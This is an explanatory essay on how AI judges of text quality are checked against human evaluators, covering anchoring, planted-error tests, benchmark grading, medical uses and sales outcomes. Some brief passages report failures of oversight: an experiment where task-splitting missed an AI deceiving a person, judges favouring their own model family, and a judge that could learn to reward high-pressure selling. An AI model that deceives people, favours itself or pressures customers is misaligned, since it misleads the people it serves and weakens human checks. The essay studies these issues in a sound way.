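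In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators labelled the texts before seeing the model's output, and an expert later reviewed items chosen mainly because the annotators and the model disagreed. This can recover labels that people overlooked, but reviewing only disagreements biases agreement upwards. Suppose an annotator and a judge agree on 80 of 100 pass/fail labels, and an expert reviews the other 20 and sides with the judge on 8. Agreement rises to 88%. It could not have fallen, however careful the expert was, because the expert could only keep the annotator's label or change it to match the judge's. If the annotator and the judge were both wrong on 5 of the other 80, the expert would not see those errors. To find them, the expert would also have to review some of the agreements, without knowing which items those were.

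Judging first doesn't save any human work on the items people label. The judge only gives them a reason to look again.

### Planted errors

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) calls uncritical approval of an AI judge's labels the "Rubber-Stamp Effect". It proposes vigilance tests, in which a team inserts wrong labels among the judge's and rewards annotators for finding them. If annotators miss many of the planted errors, they have probably missed many of the judge's real ones too.

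This is a proposal, and the paper doesn't report a trial of it. The closest evidence comes from Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted several kinds of error:

| Planted error | Share that people caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented figure | 82% |
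| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that breaks a rule in the instructions | 31% |

Everyone in the study saw suggested figures, so the low rate for rule violations may reflect the difficulty of the rules as much as anchoring. But the study shows that a vigilance test can be badly misleading if the planted errors are too easy to catch. Suppose an editor corrects 9 of a judge's real errors and catches 82% of the planted ones. If the editor catches real errors at the same rate, the judge made about 11 (9 / 0.82), and 2 remain. If the editor catches only 31% of real errors, the judge made about 29, and 20 remain. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues suggest randomly flipped labels as one option for planted errors, but these may often be easy to catch.

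Rewards may not help much either. Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but the offer had no meaningful effect. Paying participants for each error they found might work better, but the study didn't test this.

People rejected fewer figures when they had to enter a correction for each one they rejected. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy did not fall. Fewer than half of the participants had completed a survey of their attitudes a week earlier. Among them, those who liked AI and automation missed more errors than sceptics did. A team that recruits reviewers who favour the AI judge may therefore catch fewer of its errors.

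Vigilance tests also need planted labels that are clearly wrong. If researchers label a borderline comment as toxic, a reviewer may have a good reason to accept the label.

### People write the criteria and the model applies them

Another approach never asks the person to approve a verdict. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026), people decide what a good answer must contain, and a model looks for it in every answer. Each required piece of information is a "nugget". The method works in these steps:

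1. An expert reads answers in random order, without seeing which system wrote them, and highlights important passages or writes notes.
2. The expert marks each nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
3. A model turns the note into a standard question, which the expert can edit.
4. The tool shows which answers match the question, with quotations, so that the expert can make it broader or narrower.
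5. The model checks all the answers against all the nuggets, and the expert inspects the resulting ranking of systems.

For the summaries of the bridge closure, an editor might require "closed for six weeks" and mark "closed for six months" as something to avoid. The model would still decide whether "until mid-April" expressed the required point, but the editor could check this against the quotation. In EvalGen, by contrast, GPT-4 suggests criteria for the user to edit.

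Dietz argues that this prevents anchoring because the person acts before the model does. That is plausible for the choice of nuggets, but the paper presents a prototype and reports no user study. Anchoring could still occur in the later steps, when the expert sees the model's proposed wording and matches. In the last step, the expert can change the weights of the nuggets after seeing which systems rank highest, which could bias the results towards a system they prefer. Nuggets also suit questions about content better than questions about tone or how well a text reads as a whole.

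### Breaking long answers into claims

People may accept a model's verdict because checking a long answer is tiring. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name, meant to make checking easier without suggesting a verdict. The tool uses GPT-4 to split two answers into short claims, each containing one piece of information. It prints less relevant claims in paler text and links similar claims from the two answers. For example, it would show "The bridge will close for six weeks" beside "The bridge will close for six months". People can still read the full answers.

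The researchers asked 160 people to choose the more helpful of two chatbot answers, five times with the DxHF tool and five times with an ordinary page. Their choices matched the reference preferences from an existing dataset 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it. They took an average of 18 seconds longer per comparison with DxHF. The gain in agreement was 6.4 points among the 138 participants who had not reported full certainty, but they made up most of the sample, so this is weak evidence that the tool mainly helps uncertain people.

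The reference preferences did not depend on the tool, so GPT-4's claims cannot have influenced both sides of the comparison. But these preferences are other people's opinions about helpfulness, not verified answers. A smaller test with 36 people also provides little evidence about which features matter, because the results were similar. The percentages imply 72 matches in 108 comparisons with the full tool, 71 without the links and 68 without the shading.

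A model that suggests no verdict can still influence a person's verdict through the claims it extracts and emphasises. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and one participant warned that people might not read the text as a whole. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues report a clear failure of this kind. Their model split questions into smaller tasks and passed the uncertain ones to people. When the question was whether an AI was deceiving someone in a conversation that touched on gardening, the model produced tasks about gardening advice and none about deception. Splitting questions this way brought no improvement on any of the three deception datasets.

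### What a final evaluator has to contribute

An editor who approves every verdict agrees with the judge 100% of the time, and the newspaper learns nothing from the agreement. The human check adds information only if the final label depends on the editor's own reading of the output, which the right to overrule the judge does not ensure.

Anchored labels are particularly harmful when a team uses them to test or correct the judge. In the earlier example of prediction-powered inference, the corrected pass rate was 0.62 with a margin of ±0.062. If the editors had seen the judge's verdicts first and left half of its wrong passes and half of its wrong fails uncorrected, the estimate would have been 0.66 with a margin of ±0.044. Anchoring would have moved the estimate towards the judge's own 0.70 and made it look more precise.

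Help from a model can be worthwhile when the aim is to get the best verdicts in daily use. Jain and colleagues let the AI decide the sentences on which it was confident and gave the other 280 to people, whose majority vote was counted. Overall accuracy was 87.7% for the AI alone, 89.3% when people worked without help and 91.3% when they saw the evidence. In Xu and colleagues' study, a similar division of work added only 0.4 percentage points to GPT-5-mini's 68.9% accuracy. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the items, and the model's confidence did not identify those items well.

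A team can estimate its own share of such items by having editors label a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. It can use the same sample to estimate how strongly the verdicts influence editors. If editors disagree with the judge on 20% of these items but change only 5% of the verdicts they review elsewhere, seeing the verdict has probably removed about three quarters of their disagreements. Some of those disagreements may have been the editors' own mistakes. To find out how many, the team could have the same editors review the judge's verdicts on the sample later, then ask someone who has seen neither the editors' labels nor the verdicts to judge the items on which the editors changed their minds.

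## Literature reviews and field use: what researchers and organisations do

Studies designed to evaluate AI judges usually compare them with people, but papers that use a judge to test something else often don't. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) measured how often papers omit this comparison in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (NLG, or natural language generation, is the production of text by software.) They collected 14,171 papers from four conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 3,334 that dealt with common open-ended tasks such as summarisation, translation and dialogue.

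Fewer than 1% of these papers used an AI judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. The share that reported human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, so AI judges are now more common than human evaluation. About 95% of papers still used automatic metrics, and BLEU remained the most common, even in dialogue research, where it correlates poorly with human ratings.

Over the whole period, 679 papers used a judge:

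| What the paper did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the judge with people | 254 | 37% |
| Used a judge and human evaluation, but reported no comparison | 179 | 26% |
| Used a judge and no human evaluation | 246 | 36% |

In about three quarters of the 179 papers without a comparison, people and the judge had rated at least one of the same qualities. With little extra work, many of these teams could probably have reported how well the two sets of ratings matched.

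The counts are approximate because language models read the papers. Three models answered yes-or-no questions about each paper, and a fourth checked the result. People also labelled 110 papers, and the models' answers matched theirs 95% of the time on whether a paper used a judge and 90% of the time on whether it reported human evaluation. On whether a paper had compared the two, the answers matched for 89% of 90 papers.

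### Whether judges are replacing human evaluation

Papers that used a judge were more likely than others to report human evaluation, and 64% of them did so, although the opposite trends in the two methods suggest that researchers are replacing people with judges. Some of this association depends on the task, since translation papers seldom used either method. After adjusting for task, year and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with a judge were still 1.28 times as likely as other papers to report human evaluation (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.41).

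They conclude that the growing use of judges is not replacing human evaluation. That goes further than the result allows, because the regression compares different papers and can't show what one team would have done without a judge. A well-funded team may add both a judge and human raters, while a smaller team drops its raters because a judge is available. The first team's papers would produce the association even though the second team had replaced its raters with a judge. This possibility fits the trends for single tasks. As judges spread after 2023, human evaluation dipped in dialogue and summarisation research and dropped steeply in question answering.

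The published results also vary by criterion. In 70 papers whose results people extracted by hand, judges' correlations with human ratings were moderately high for overall quality, but the medians for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. The fluency correlations may be low partly because recent models nearly always write fluently, which leaves few differences to rank. The true correlations could be lower than the published ones if teams are more likely to report favourable comparisons.

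### Judges in healthcare research

Two reviews from 2026 looked at medicine, where a mistaken verdict could let a harmful answer through. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies that used judges to assess clinical notes, diagnostic reasoning, answers to medical questions and communication with patients. OpenAI's models were the most common judges. When researchers compared a judge with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but it varied considerably between tasks. This finding doesn't cover judges in studies that made no such comparison.

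Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, counted the experts in a smaller set of 49 studies:

| Human experts involved | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 26.5% |
| 1 to 4 | 21 | 42.9% |
| 5 to 19 | 10 | 20.4% |
| 20 or more | 5 | 10.2% |

Among the studies that included experts, the median number was three. With so few, it is hard to distinguish an AI judge's errors from one doctor's habits.

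Only 13 of the 49 studies tested their judge for any kind of bias. Three tested the effect of answer order, two tested self-preference and one tested length. Most studies had no pair of answers to swap, because 42 mainly scored one answer at a time, so the small number of order tests is less worrying than the small number of self-preference tests. GPT models were the only judges in 27 studies, and Li and colleagues argue that a judge from the same family as the model it grades may share that model's gaps in knowledge. For example, both might accept the same outdated drug dose.

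The reasoning is plausible, but the review doesn't measure how often such shared errors occur. A doctor who labelled the answers independently could expose these errors, so the 13 studies without experts are the most vulnerable to them. Even doctors are an uncertain standard for harder questions. In MedHELM, a benchmark with 49 clinicians, agreement between a panel of models and the clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, and agreement among the clinicians was 0.43.

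Most of this work was still at the research stage. One of the 49 studies described a system in production and four described prototypes. Li and colleagues propose stricter checks for uses with greater clinical risk, but their framework is still conceptual.

### The dispute over search results

Information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, has relied on human relevance labels for decades. Nobody can label the whole web, so organisers of shared evaluations such as TREC gather the documents that the participating systems ranked highest and have people label those. A later system may return good documents that nobody has labelled. The problem is worse for systems that write their own answers, since the same answer can be worded in many ways.

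An AI judge could fill these gaps almost instantly and at low cost, which is the main argument for replacing people. Dietz and colleagues, who hold a range of views on the question, report that Microsoft uses OpenAI's models to label Bing search results, and that Umbrela, a tool based on a similar prompt, has labelled documents for a TREC task. They also describe proposals by other researchers for test collections in which a model writes the queries as well as the labels.

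Ian Soboroff objects that this approach amounts to "setting that LLM as a ceiling on performance". Suppose a judge labels 90 of 100 documents correctly. A search system that is right about all 100 would score only 90%, while one that repeats the judge's 10 errors and agrees with it on the rest would get a perfect score. A better judge would narrow the gap, but the systems most worth testing are those that might be more accurate than the judge.

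Circularity, which arises when the judge or something that resembles it becomes part of the system under test, makes this worse. Dietz and colleagues demonstrated this by using Umbrela to reorder the documents found by systems submitted to a 2024 TREC task. They then scored the new rankings with human labels and with Umbrela's own. The reordering improved the results according to the human labels, so a search company would have good reason to build such a judge into its product. But Umbrela could no longer grade the systems reliably. Its labels and the human labels differed on which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant documents near the top, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human labels.

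This is an extreme case because the same tool did the ranking and the grading. Weaker forms can arise by accident, for example when developers train a system on labels from the judge that will later grade it. Reserving one judge for evaluation reduces the risk but does not remove it, because different models learn from much of the same text.

*Who Determines What Is Relevant?*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, raises the related question of why a model that can judge relevance well enough to define the right answer shouldn't produce the answer itself. The column concedes that a smaller system trained on the judge's labels might be cheaper or faster. Checking a result may also be easier than finding it. Its other objections include bias against under-represented groups of users and the acceptance of on-topic misinformation, such as a page claiming that lemons cure cancer. Better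 models may reduce those problems, but they don't remove the ceiling or the circularity.

Instead of full replacement, the column proposes a spectrum with four levels:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| Human judgement | People decide everything, with at most simple aids such as highlighted keywords |
| Model in the loop | People decide using a model's summaries, or people and models each take the decisions they are good at |
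| Human in the loop | A person accepts or rejects a model's label, or picks the best of several |
| Fully automated | The model decides alone |

The levels differ in how much of the work people do, but people who do more of the work don't necessarily provide more independent evidence. Because people tend to accept a model's suggestions, someone who labels 200 randomly chosen documents without seeing the judge's labels tests the judge better than someone who approves 10,000 of its labels.

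### Benchmarks that people still grade

Some machine learning benchmarks keep people as final evaluators because the work is too complex for an AI judge to inspect. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects, including product animations, floor plans and music arrangements. Professionals had already completed each project, taking 28.9 hours on average. An AI system receives the client's brief and input files and must produce the same kind of work.

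An evaluator then studies the brief, the files and the professional's version, compares the AI's version with them, and gives it one of three grades:

1. It is worse than the professional's work, and a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets that standard and is better overall.

Three evaluators grade each project separately and explain their grades in writing. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects graded 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They instruct evaluators to judge as a client would so that personal taste matters less.

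The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, which the paper presents as high reliability. But almost every project failed, and the best system's automation rate was only 2.5%. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time by chance. The figure therefore shows that evaluators agreed most of the work was inadequate, but it is little evidence of whether they would agree on which projects deserve to pass. When they compared two AI versions and could call a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% for random guessing.

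Evaluators also know which version is the professional's, and they spend an average of only 11.4 minutes on each project. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them longer to inspect the work.

The organisations behind the index have since tried to automate the grading. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* described a judge that opens both versions in ordinary software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The developers set its pass threshold so that its results for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. They then applied it to two new models:

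| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge passed more than twice as many projects as people did. A threshold fitted to one set of systems had failed on the next. The judge's ranking of the models still correlated closely with the human ranking (0.90), so its developers consider it useful for tracking relative progress. Even that use is limited, because the judge's results for the two new models differ by about two projects in 240, compared with five in the human results.

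One of GPT-5.5's failures suggests a reason. A client asked for a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive AI-generated picture alongside a crude, malformed 3D model. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice the defects. According to the Center for AI Safety, operating professional software is among current agents' weakest skills, so an AI judge may fail at the same step as the system it grades.

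People therefore still do all the official grading. On its public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Scale Labs describes manual evaluation by trained experts and acknowledges that the cost makes frequent testing difficult. The description still gives the original procedure of three evaluators and the original 94.4% agreement, although models' scores have risen since. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham noted in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that there was no published figure for how many people graded the later models.

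### GDPval's experts and its automated grader

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quotation or an insurance report. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts from the relevant occupation compare a model's work with a professional's, without labels showing which was which. Comparisons took over an hour on average. The experts may sometimes have recognised a model by its style, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally named itself.

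The researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5 and tested it on the benchmark's 220 public tasks. A preference for the model's work counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the professional's work as 0. For each comparison,

agreement = 1 − |expert's score − grader's score|

If the expert prefers the professional's work and the grader calls a tie, agreement is 0.5. Agreement averaged 65.7% between the grader and an expert, compared with a matched human baseline of 70.8% between two experts.

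Both figures should be compared with a baseline above zero, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% by this formula, and 57% if the experts called ties in 14% of cases. The five-point gap is therefore a larger share of what the grader could have achieved when measured from that baseline instead of from zero. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and alpha less suitable here because the scores are ordered, but alpha and weighted kappa can both account for ordering.

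The grader agreed less with experts on work from OpenAI's more capable models. Two possible reasons are self-preference and the fact that experts also agree less with one another when a model's work is close to a professional's. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not grade them reliably, for example those that required internet access or assessing sounds other than speech. They recommend expert grading as the main method and do not consider the grader a full substitute.

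Epoch AI, which republishes the official results, still describes them as blinded comparisons by experts. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a separate version, uses the same public tasks with models as judges and ranks systems by Elo, a rating calculated from wins and losses as in chess. It first used Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge and included no human work, so it could rank models but could not compare them with professionals. According to the systems-analysis.ru wiki page *GDPval-AA v2*, a revision in June 2026 introduced a rotating panel of three judges and set the rating of human experts' work at about 1,000. A rating above that level means that, in the judgement of other models, a model has outperformed professionals. The Remote Labor Index's experience suggests treating this comparison with professionals more cautiously than the ranking of models.

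Some benchmarks of professional work don't need human graders. APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, has a model check each answer against a list of specific facts. Brand and Burnham find this reasonable because the items are fairly objective. A judge can more easily check whether a legal memo identifies the right category of data than assess whether a client would pay for an animation.

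### Judge scores and actual sales

All these checks compare a judge with somebody's opinion of the work, but a company may care more about later outcomes, such as sales. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's scores were associated with sales on a Chinese matchmaking platform. Parents there talk to an agent about finding a partner for their adult child, and can then buy a subscription for ¥469 to ¥1,688.

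The sample contained 60 conversations led by human agents, of which 25 had ended in a verified payment and 35 had not. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. These are the rank correlations between the scores and whether the customer paid:

| Criterion | Correlation with a sale |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing, or knowing when to advance and when to pause | 0.35 |
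| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Remembering earlier parts of the conversation | 0.02 |
| Weighted overall score | 0.27 |

Only the correlations for customer needs and pacing remained statistically significant after a correction for testing seven criteria. Both persisted when Chen and colleagues controlled for conversation length. The overall score correlated less strongly with sales than either criterion, probably because it included criteria with little connection to sales, but they did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

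Giving pacing 40% of the weight and ignoring memory raised the overall correlation to 0.35. That figure is probably too high, since the researchers had already seen which criteria mattered. When they repeatedly chose weights on three quarters of the conversations and tested them on the rest, the average correlation was 0.29, compared with 0.18 for equal weights. Each test had only 15 conversations, and the results varied widely.

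A pilot with 14 conversations had found the opposite, with higher average scores for the conversations that did not lead to a sale. But all three sales in the pilot came from human agents, and the ten conversations led by an AI agent produced none. The comparison therefore mixed up the quality of a conversation with the kind of agent, so the larger study used only human agents. As a result, it doesn't show whether the scores predict sales for an AI agent, which the platform would want to know before deploying one.

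Chen and colleagues argue that their results concern the rubric rather than the judge, and that memory had no association with sales because it doesn't matter to customers. The study can't establish this, because nobody checked the scores against human ratings, and the judge may have been poor at assessing memory. The judge also read each conversation in full, including any discussion of the purchase, so it might have rated the pacing higher because the customer was willing to buy. The researchers acknowledge that a cooperative customer can make an agent's pacing look good. If that happened here, raising the pacing score would not raise sales.

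How well an AI judge agrees with human raters can differ from how well it predicts an outcome. Suppose a newspaper's judge matches its editors perfectly on which summaries of a story about a bridge closure are clear, and the newspaper then asks readers when the bridge will reopen. If readers of the approved summaries answer no better than readers of the rejected ones, the editors' standard is a poor guide to what readers understand, even though the judge has reproduced it correctly. Another judge might disagree with the editors and still identify the summaries that readers understand best.

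The two kinds of correlation also need to be judged by different standards. A judge can in principle match a rater's scores almost exactly, because both assess the same text. Whether a parent buys a subscription also depends on money, family and what competitors offer, which the judge cannot learn from the conversation. A correlation of 0.27 could therefore be poor or close to the best possible. The researchers could have checked this by asking experienced sales staff to score the same 60 conversations, then comparing how well the staff's scores and the judge's scores correlated with purchases.

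An outcome may be no better a standard than an opinion. Half of the successful conversations that Chen and colleagues examined showed a loss of trust after the purchase, and 43% mentioned a refund. If the platform adjusted its judge to predict first payments as accurately as possible, the judge could reward the pressure that led customers to buy something they soon wanted to return.
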